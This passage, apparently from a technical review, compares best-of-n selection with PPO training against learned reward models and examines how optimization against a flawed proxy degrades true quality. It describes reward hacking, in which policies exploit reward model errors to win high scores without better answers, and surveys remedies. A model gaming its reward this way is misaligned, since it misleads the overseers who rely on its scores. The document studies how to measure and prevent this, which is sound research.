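The experiments support the slow growth with $M$. Curves in $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit about equally well for the 0.6B proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better in statistical tests for the 1.7B and 4B proxies. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels ($R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963), about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The fit was good even though the gold scores for individual prompts didn't exactly follow a bell curve.

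The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so they covered between two and 1,000 prompts. The results therefore show the value of adding comparisons on new prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect.

The paper also reports nearly identical fits for the exponentially tilted policy, which it approximates without training a policy, by reweighting the answers that best-of-n chooses from. Since best-of-n is often close to the tilted policy, this agreement is little evidence of whether PPO would follow the same law.

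### Who won?

The table lists the direct comparisons so far, with PPO or A2C always giving one answer per question after training.

| Study | Winner | Measure | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Tie | Human judgments at equal average reward-model score | Best-of-n: up to 512 summaries per post in direct comparisons. PPO: about 320 GPU-days to train the larger 6.7B model |
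| Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT | Best-of-n | Human win rate against the behavior-cloned model: 68% vs. 58% | Best-of-n: 64 browsing sessions per question. PPO: about 1.2 million training steps |
| Menick and colleagues, Natural Questions | Best-of-n | Plausible and supported answers: 80.0% vs. 60.9% | Best-of-n: 64 answers per question. A2C: 520 training steps |
| Menick and colleagues, ELI5 | Best-of-n | Plausible and supported answers: 57.9% vs. 46.3% | Same as above |
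| Gao and colleagues, instructions | Best-of-n at small KL divergences, PPO at its peak | Gold reward | Best-of-n: up to 60,000 answers per prompt |
| Dubois and colleagues, human labels | PPO | Human win rate against Davinci003: 55.1% vs. 50.7% | Best-of-n: 16 or 1,024 answers per instruction. Most methods trained in under two hours on eight GPUs |
| Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 labels | Best-of-n | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Best-of-n: 1,024 answers per instruction |

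## Why did best-of-n beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT?

Nakano and colleagues suggested four reasons why best-of-64 improved on the behavior-cloned model more than PPO did, but didn't run experiments to separate their effects. Best-of-64 had more attempts at each question. It could also evaluate web searches after getting the results. The reward model had been trained mostly on behavior-cloned and best-of-n answers, so it may have been less reliable at scoring PPO's answers. Finally, PPO needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs very little.

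### More attempts at each question

A bad search or a muddled paragraph can ruin any one answer. With 64 attempts, only one has to go well, provided that the reward model gives it the highest score.

Best-of-n's lead in WebGPT disappeared when PPO got just as many attempts, as we would expect if the extra attempts explain the lead. Labelers preferred the PPO model to the behavior-cloned model when each generated one answer, and the two were about equal when each generated 64.

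A rough calculation suggests that PPO's training improved answers about as much as choosing the best of four attempts. It assumes that the reward model's scores for a question follow a bell curve, and that human preference (in log-odds) rises in proportion to the selected answer's score. On average, the best of four answers scores 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 scores about 2.35 above it. Best-of-4 should therefore get 44% of best-of-64's gain, or 0.33 in log-odds, which gives a 58% win rate, the same as PPO's. If the reward model becomes less reliable at high scores, best-of-4 would get a larger share of the gain, and fewer than four attempts would be enough to match PPO.

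Sampling more answers doesn't guarantee that best-of-n will beat reinforcement learning. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, PPO with one answer did better than best-of-n with at least 16 answers. The number of answers also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning achieved so little in WebGPT, where PPO ran for more than a million steps against the same reward model that made best-of-64 work so well.

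### Judging searches after seeing the results

A model has no access to a page's contents until it follows the link. Suppose any search has a 30% chance of finding a useful page, whatever the search terms. Training can't raise that chance, but four independent attempts have a 76% chance of finding at least one such page, and the reward model can then select the answer that uses it.

WebGPT's policy had some hindsight within a session, because it received each page before choosing its next command and could go back and search again. But it couldn't write several answers from different sources and compare them. In its 2022 post, OpenAI favors this explanation, saying that best-of-64 won "perhaps in part" because it browsed many more websites.

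Nakano and colleagues found that the answering phase accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, which limits how much of best-of-n's advantage varied browsing can explain. Suppose that each phase independently contributes half of the variance. If the model wrote all 64 answers from one set of quotes, the standard deviation of the scores would fall to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of its usual value. Best-of-64's gain in log-odds would shrink in proportion, from 0.75 to 0.53, and its win rate would fall from 68% to 63%. On these assumptions, varied browsing helped, but best-of-64 would have beaten PPO's 58% without it.

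GopherCite provides a partial test. It never had to choose search terms, yet best-of-64 still improved it much more than reinforcement learning did, so choosing among sources afterward may matter more than the choice of search terms. Menick and colleagues also tested the supervised model on short factual questions. When it used only Wikipedia pages, best-of-64 raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 58.3% to 74.8%. With pages from the whole web, the share rose from 50.4% to 80.0%. Single answers were worse with the wider range of pages and selection helped more, as the hindsight explanation predicts, but each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so this is only suggestive.

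The pattern across studies also fits this explanation. Human judges most clearly preferred best-of-n to reinforcement learning in WebGPT and GopherCite, where answers depended on web pages. But these two studies differ in many other ways from the studies of summaries and general instructions.

### Answers the reward model hadn't learned to judge

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. WebGPT's comparisons came mostly from behavior-cloned and best-of-n policies, so people had already judged many answers selected by a reward model. Training on those judgments could correct some of the mistakes that best-of-n exposes, but the reward model had received much less of this correction on PPO's answers. The mismatch between PPO's training questions and the comparisons was greatest for trivia, which made up a tenth of the questions but only 134 of the 21,548 comparisons.

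PPO moved about 12 nats from the reference policy, the behavior-cloned model, while best-of-64 moves at most 3.2. Suppose the reward model badly overrates some kind of answer that the behavior-cloned model writes once in 160,000 attempts. Best-of-64 can make that kind of answer at most 64 times as common, so it would appear for no more than one question in 2,500. A policy 12 nats from the reference could write it every time.

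PPO could have done this, but the distance alone doesn't show that it did. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy can move far in directions where the reward model stays accurate, and that even a small move can do harm if the reward model is wrong near the starting point. WebGPT's 12 nats are also summed over a whole episode, so harmless changes in how the model searches and scrolls count toward the total.

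Still, PPO's gain was small for a KL divergence of 12 nats. If the gain equaled that of best-of-4, sampling could have achieved it with 0.64 nats, about a nineteenth as much. In OpenAI's earlier summarization work, PPO probably needed only three to four times the KL divergence of best-of-n for the same gain.

Nakano and colleagues found that the validation reward model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but not when they had used reinforcement learning against a reward model. They don't report the size or direction of its errors on PPO's answers, but it most likely scored them too highly. If PPO had exploited only mistakes unique to the original reward model, the validation model would have given those answers low scores, in agreement with people. Its failure suggests that the two models shared the mistakes.

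WebGPT's reward models may well have shared mistakes, because they started from behavior-cloned models and learned from the same pool of labelers. In a study of ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. When each reward model picked the best of n answers, the others rated its choices significantly higher if they shared its pretraining. Reinforcement learning on summaries made the reward models' scores diverge more, especially under a weak KL penalty and when their pretraining differed.

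A validation model with the same pretraining can therefore miss errors that a more independent one would catch. Different pretraining only partly solves this, since Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures common to all their reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors once optimization begins.

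If unfamiliar answers were the problem, training the reward model on the policy's own answers should help. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the training data of five reward models for a 2.8B policy. The share of prompts paired with the starting policy's own answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest were paired with answers from an existing dataset. An established reward model served as the gold reward. The reward model trained only on the existing dataset correctly ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's.

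Razin and colleagues found that reward models worked poorly for training a policy when they were accurate on the dataset's answers but inaccurate on the policy's own. These reward models also tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people want. This supports the explanation, but WebGPT's mismatch was milder because its reward model had been trained on many answers from the starting policy. Training reward models on the policy's own answers also widened the gap between their scores for good and bad answers, which can speed up policy training for a different reason, discussed below.

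*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is closer to WebGPT's situation. It used AlpacaFarm's simulated judges to retrain the reward model over several rounds, optimizing the policy again each time. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, and the performance gains shrank.

Gao and colleagues' experiments are evidence against giving much weight to the reward model's unfamiliarity with PPO's answers. Their proxy reward models were trained only on the starting policy's answers, so PPO faced the same disadvantage, yet its gold reward peaked higher than best-of-n's. Evidently, a policy can improve a great deal despite giving unfamiliar answers before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. It is unclear whether WebGPT's PPO had passed that point by 12 nats. According to OpenAI's post, true quality typically began to fall at around 10 nats in settings such as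 summarization, but that figure may not apply to WebGPT, whose episodes were much longer than a summary.

### Tuning

A PPO run with a poor learning rate or stopping point can miss most of the improvement that the reward model makes possible. If this happened in WebGPT, better tuning would have narrowed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

Nakano and colleagues found that most of PPO's settings needed no tuning and that the learning rate mattered most. They also used very large batches, which slowed the policy's drift at first, so the exact strength of the KL penalty mattered less. Best-of-n also requires choosing a temperature and n, but changing them doesn't require a new training run, so a poor choice is easy to correct.

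When to stop PPO training was probably the hardest choice. For a given limit on drift, Nakano and colleagues chose the stopping point by the reward model's score, which PPO learns to inflate. They couldn't rely on the validation reward model because it failed on PPO's answers, and they could use human evaluations only sparingly. So the reward model's errors partly caused the tuning problem.

AlpacaFarm, where PPO could be tuned cheaply in simulation, gives only a rough idea of how much better tuning might have helped in WebGPT, because the tasks are so different. PPO's gain there, 0.43 in log-odds, would have given WebGPT's PPO a 61% win rate, still well below best-of-n's 68%.

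### When a good ranking makes a poor teacher

A reward model might work better for selection than for training even if it makes no errors. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can still be bad for reinforcement learning.

The reason is that PPO and similar methods learn from differences in score. Suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability $p$ and a dull one otherwise, and the good one scores $\Delta$ points higher. Increasing the log-odds of the good answer raises the average reward at a rate of

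$$p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{while the variance of the reward is} \qquad p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a lead of two points gives a rate of 0.18. A lead of 0.02 points gives 0.0018, so training changes the policy very slowly. Best-of-64 returns the good answer 99.9% of the time in both cases.

Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time training needs to achieve a fixed improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, with other factors held constant. Dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound. The variance is taken over the answers that the starting policy is likely to write, so a reward model that suits one policy can be nearly useless for another.

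They tested this by altering the gold reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the answers less. The altered reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five learned reward models. Although it was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Across these six rewards, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations describe early training, and with longer training the learned reward models could still lead to reward hacking.

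Low variance in the reward scores is probably not the main reason for WebGPT's result. It makes a policy move slowly, but WebGPT's policy moved 12 nats before Nakano and colleagues deliberately stopped it. Their version of PPO also rescaled the learning signal in each batch, which would partly compensate if the scores were close together.

Best-of-n also gains nothing when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward. In *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), a language model wrote reasoning to help a fixed scorer rank documents, and the reward was the quality of the ranking. All eight samples for a prompt received the same reward 73% of the time. GRPO, which learns by comparing samples for the same prompt, gets no signal from these ties. But best-of-8 raised the average reward by only 0.019, from 0.920, so neither method had much to gain.

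*RewardBench 2* compared selection and training across a larger set of reward models. It scored 113 reward models on a benchmark that tests whether they can find the correct answer among several candidates. It then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from an 8B model on seven tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-16 results.

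They also ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from the same 8B model. For PPO, the benchmark could identify only the bad reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Performance dropped significantly if the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, although the benchmark scores still predicted best-of-n results well.

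Different starting models can't explain WebGPT's result, because the reward model and the PPO policy both started from the same behavior-cloned model. Their prompts also mostly matched, apart from the trivia questions. The experiment shows that a reward model's success at selecting answers is weak evidence that it will work for training.

Benchmarks don't always predict best-of-n results better than they predict PPO results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

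### Why combining the methods added little

Picking the best of 64 PPO answers did not give the best results, even though PPO's answers were better on average than the behavior-cloned model's. Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons. PPO and the selection step both optimized the same reward model, so selection could favor the same reward model mistakes that PPO had already learned to exploit. PPO had also made the policy's answers less varied, which left selection fewer distinct answers to choose from.

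The win rates suggest how much less best-of-64 helped the PPO model than the behavior-cloned model. Before best-of-64, the PPO model was ahead by 0.32 in log-odds, and best-of-64 added 0.75 to the behavior-cloned model. If preferences are consistent and the two models performed equally well with best-of-64, it added only about 0.43 to the PPO model, or 57% as much.

If the answers had become too similar, their reward-model scores would be close together, and picking the top one would raise the score only slightly. If repeated optimization had instead made selection favor answers that the reward model overrates, the score would rise as usual, but people wouldn't prefer the result. WebGPT doesn't report the scores needed to distinguish these cases.

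GopherCite shows some signs of selection favoring mistakes. On explanatory questions, raters found a smaller share of the reinforcement learning model's answers plausible as the number of samples grew. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n still produced the most answers that were both plausible and supported on those questions, so the second round of optimization helped overall there.

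Nakano and colleagues proposed changing the reinforcement learning objective to train a policy that does well under best-of-n. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) develops such an objective, which multiplies each answer's contribution to training by $N u^{N-1}$, the same factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at percentile $u$. With N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile counts 34 times as much as usual, and a median answer counts for almost nothing. Failed attempts then matter little as long as one succeeds, which encourages the policy to keep its answers varied. But training also depends more on the highest scores, so this objective wouldn't correct for a reward model that overrates some answers.

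### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that best-of-n had more attempts, because its lead vanished when PPO had as many. Unfamiliar answers are the next best-supported explanation. The evidence from WebGPT is indirect, but the failure of the validation reward model is hard to explain without some problem of this kind, and later experiments with retrained reward models also support this explanation. Hindsight about web pages probably contributed a smaller part of the gain, and is one of the ways extra attempts help. Poor tuning is plausible, but there is little evidence that it could account for the whole gap. Low reward variance is well supported as a general mechanism, but there is little evidence that it explains WebGPT's result.

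The missing experiment would retrain the reward model on comparisons of PPO's own answers, then compare PPO with best-of-n at equal compute per question. It would need a control because any new data might help. In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. One reward model would get new comparisons of PPO's answers, and another would get the same number of new comparisons of the behavior-cloned model's answers. PPO would then start again from the behavior-cloned model against each reward model. The iterated study found this kind of restart robust, while other ways of starting a new round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization.

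People would then compare the PPO and behavior-cloned models at one attempt each and at 64 each. If unfamiliar answers held PPO back, the version trained with comparisons of PPO's answers should beat the control and stay ahead of the behavior-cloned model even at 64 attempts. If it does no better than the control, the number of attempts would explain more of best-of-n's advantage. Running best-of-64 on answers all written from a single browsing session would show how much of the gain came from visiting more websites.

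## Why does picking from more samples eventually give worse answers, and what prevents it?

Drawing more samples helps only while higher-scoring answers tend to be better. Random errors in the scores weaken this relationship but don't reverse it, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the reward model predicts. Quality falls only if the reward model badly overrates many of the highest-scoring answers.

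### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues used them to interpret their overoptimization curves.

- *Regressional*: the proxy is quality plus noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
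- *Extremal*: optimization leads to answers outside the range where the proxy tracked quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.
- *Causal*: the proxy and quality are correlated, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer needn't make it more informative.
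- *Adversarial*: as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, adversaries try to game the proxy.

Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data, and thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial ones. That leaves noise and unfamiliar answers as explanations for their curves.

### Noise alone doesn't make quality fall

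Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality $q$ plus independent noise $z$, and that both follow bell curves centered on zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}\; s.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Best-of-n selects only by score, so this also applies to the answer it picks. The table shows the averages when both variances are one.

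| n | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

This reward model ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly, yet quality never falls as the number of samples grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward did fall, so they concluded that either the noise was of a different kind or another factor also contributed.

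They suggest that in their fitted laws, noise mostly affects $\alpha$, the initial gain per unit of distance, and unfamiliar answers are mostly responsible for $\beta$, which bends the curve down. In their formula for retraining the reward model partway through a run, the benefit depends on $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so retraining would not recover the gain lost to noise.

Quality can keep rising even if the errors depend on quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved this for normally distributed errors that are correlated with quality. If quality varies more than the errors do, the average quality of answers above a score threshold keeps growing as the threshold rises. Under these assumptions, expected quality is linear in the score, so it can't rise and then fall.

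Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that score and quality become almost uncorrelated among the top-scoring answers. In the equal-variance example, the correlation is 0.71 overall, but only 0.26 among answers that score more than three standard deviations above average. They call this "benign" Goodhart because quality is still rising. So if a reward model can barely rank its top answers, that doesn't necessarily mean n is too large.

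### Rare mistakes can make it fall

Now suppose that the reward model scores answers to the question about bad words with perfect accuracy, except for one answer in 1,000. These exceptions cite an impressive source that doesn't support their claims, and the reward model always scores them highest. Suppose also that the ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the misleading ones have a quality of −3.

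| n | Chance that the winner is misleading | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

Quality peaks at about n = 70. The benefit of choosing among ordinary answers grows very slowly with n, while the chance of drawing a misleading answer at first grows almost in proportion to n.

This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy one. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many samples are safe. That number depends on how the reward model scores answers too rare to affect its accuracy much.

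Gao and colleagues expected failures on unfamiliar answers to be the main reason their gold reward fell. They interpreted the smaller $\beta$ of larger reward models as a sign that those models are more robust. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't test it by examining which answers the reward models overrated.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise that is occasionally enormous can also undo the gains from selection. A distribution is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns, if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

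Such a policy copies the reference policy nearly all the time and very rarely gives an answer with a gigantic score. For example, suppose that the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so the reference policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more. The cost is approximately

$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats},$$

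or 0.15 after a small correction for the other 99% of answers. Giving answers that score above a million, once in 100,000 questions, achieves a similar gain for only 0.0003 nats. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 points.

If quality is light-tailed, true quality barely changes, because nearly all of the answers are the same as before. A KL penalty provides almost no protection, since the policy incurs very little of it. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although quality only fails to improve.

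The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Best-of-n has a similar weakness, although it doesn't optimize a penalized reward. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting answers that score above a threshold, which is roughly what best-of-n does at large n. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. Average quality can rise and then fall in this case, but it doesn't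 end up below where it started.

**Are real reward models heavy-tailed?** A reward model's scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a language model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts. But they can look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens, and the larger one also on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed bell curves, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

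An algorithm that edits text to raise its score found text scoring 2.24 at best, compared with an average of 0.33, but a language model would almost never write that text. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference policy and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a serious problem for the two reward models. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

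### When errors depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on quality. They give an example in which this dependence causes trouble even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

In their example, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The reward model scores answers accurately when their quality is more than one standard deviation from average, but adds noise with a standard deviation of two to the scores of the mediocre answers in between. These assumptions imply that answers scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those scoring above 4 have an average quality of 0.32. The average is lower above 4 because about one answer in 55 is a mediocre one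 that noise lifts past that score, while only about one in 30,000 is actually that good.

(Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches zero at very high thresholds. It actually approaches one, because the highest scores come from answers near the top of the noisy range, but it still can't grow without limit.)

If the noise were equally large for all answers, quality would keep rising, a fifth as fast as the score. Scoring the best answers more accurately makes the outcome worse here because they no longer get the random score boosts that let them compete with overrated mediocre answers.

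Dependence can also make heavy-tailed errors more harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Assuming independence, they proved that the tail of the errors determines which law applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and constructed a case where the largest errors occur on the worst answers. Average quality then falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A developer therefore can't determine from the shape of the tail alone whether heavy optimization is safe.

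### Is best-of-n a bad way to use a flawed reward model?

Theorists disagree about how much best-of-n itself is responsible for the worse answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that other ways of choosing among the same samples have better guarantees than best-of-n. This seems to contradict Sriraman and Block's result that best-of-n is nearly optimal when n is well chosen, but the two papers use different measures of error and success.

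Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, over the reference policy's answers. We can write this as $\varepsilon^2$. They measure success by average true reward, and compare best-of-n with some better policy $\pi^*$. Their measure of coverage is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

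which is how many times more likely the better policy's answers are than under the reference policy, on average. If the better policy just restricts the reference policy to its best tenth of answers, $C = 10$. A lower value means better coverage.

With rewards between 0 and $R$, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. As in Sriraman and Block's bound, the first term shrinks as n grows, while the second, the risk of overoptimization, increases.

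The square root arises because a large error on a rare answer adds little to the average error. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ and scores all others correctly, and the reference policy produces that kind with probability $1/n$. The average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, but best-of-n will draw at least one such answer about 63% of the time.

Even with the best choice of n, the guarantee for best-of-n only limits its shortfall to an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, these are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap actually occurs for some combinations of policy and reward model. Under a stronger form of coverage, in which no single answer is much more likely under the better policy than under the reference policy,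 best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the best possible guarantee. Even then, too large an n can cause overoptimization.

Sriraman and Block instead use the share of misranked pairs and the win rate. They argue that squared error is a poor fit for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer is picked. They also question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare answers.

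In the example with misleading answers, the best n depends on whether we measure average quality or win rate. Suppose the misleading answers have a quality of −300 instead of −3. The squared error becomes enormous, and the n that maximizes average quality drops from about 70 to 2. But the reward model still misranks 0.2% of pairs, and a misleading answer still loses just one comparison, so the win rate against a single answer from the reference policy peaks at 94% at about n = 31 in both cases.

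Sriraman and Block explain the disagreement in similar terms. Huang and colleagues' worst cases involve rare answers that greatly affect average reward but hardly affect the win rate. The results are therefore compatible, and which one matters depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot whose answers vary mildly in quality, but it is dangerous to rely on if a rare bad answer can do far more harm than a typical good answer does good.

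The two measures agree when every answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case if n is chosen well.

### Capping how much selection can favor an answer

With n samples, best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Both papers propose methods that limit this factor independently of n.

Huang and colleagues call theirs inference-time pessimism. It works as follows:

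1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff such that the scores exceed it by an average of $\beta$, counting scores below the cutoff as zero.
3. Choose an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

For example, take four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and set $\beta = 0.5$. The cutoff is 2.5, because the excesses over it are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which average $\beta$. The method aims to return the answer that scores 4 three-quarters of the time, and the one that scores 3 otherwise. It uses rejection sampling, so these probabilities are approximate. However many samples there are, no answer can become more than about $R/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the base model. With the right $\beta$, the method matches the best possible guarantee for average reward.

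Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the reference policy. On grade-school mathematics, best-of-8,192 with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant.

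The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported results for its best $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in these experiments, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer samples.

Sriraman and Block's own method is simpler. It draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ of scores. With $M = 64$ and 6,400 samples, it picks at random from the top 100. In the example with one misleading answer in 1,000, it returns a misleading answer about 6.4% of the time even with a million samples, while best-of-n would almost always return one.

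They prove that this method has nearly the best possible guarantee for win rate, and that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse by that measure. The paper is theoretical and reports no measured gains. They expect best-of-n to remain the more common choice when performance doesn't need to hold up as n grows.

Neither method needs true quality scores to run, but the right $\beta$ or $M$ depends on how wrong the reward model is. A developer would have to estimate that error from trusted judgments, or accept a cautious setting that gives up some of the gain.

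### Stopping at the hacking threshold

If a developer can measure true quality on a sample of answers, the direct remedy is to find where it peaks and stop there. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds it. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves

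$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

for n, where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers at percentile $u$.

The left side has the same sign as the change in true quality when n increases slightly. The factor $1 + n\log u$ is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. At n = 64 it changes sign at about the 98.4th percentile, so increasing n shifts probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. The hacking threshold is the value of n at which this shift stops improving true quality.

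Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality has at most one turning point as n changes. This holds if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, but it doesn't hold for every reward model. If quality rises, dips and then recovers as the proxy score increases, it can do the same as n increases, and the equation can have more than one solution.

For ordinary best-of-n, the estimator in WebGPT's appendix could find the peak from the same scores by estimating quality at every n. HedgeTune is more useful for methods with settings besides n, such as soft best-of-n. This method samples n answers and returns answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is that answer's score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches best-of-n. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and $\lambda = 1$, it returns the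 top answer 64% of the time and the next one 24%.

HedgeTune fixes n and raises $\lambda$ until true quality is no longer correlated with the proxy percentile among the answers that soft best-of-n would return. Beyond that point, favoring higher scores more strongly would lower true quality.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt, with a proxy they had reversed for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50 onward, the tuned soft version had about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. This shows that the method works when the flaw is known, but it is little evidence of how often real reward models have such a flaw.

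They then trained 44M-parameter reward models on labels from a larger reward model, reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Where best-of-n overoptimized, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. In runs where the proxy always conflicted with true quality, ignoring the reward model ($\lambda = 0$) worked best.

HedgeTune needs more information about true quality than the other remedies do, because it requires true scores for a representative set of answers, though only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a stronger language model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The threshold is then only as trustworthy as the model that supplied the scores. It is also an average over prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the safe n for each one.

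### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to lower the scores of answers that the reward model is probably bad at judging. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second, smaller network called a predictor. They sample ordinary answers from the language model and train the predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its error should then be small on familiar answers and large on unusual ones. Best-of-n selects by

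$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{reward model score} - w \times \text{prediction error},$$

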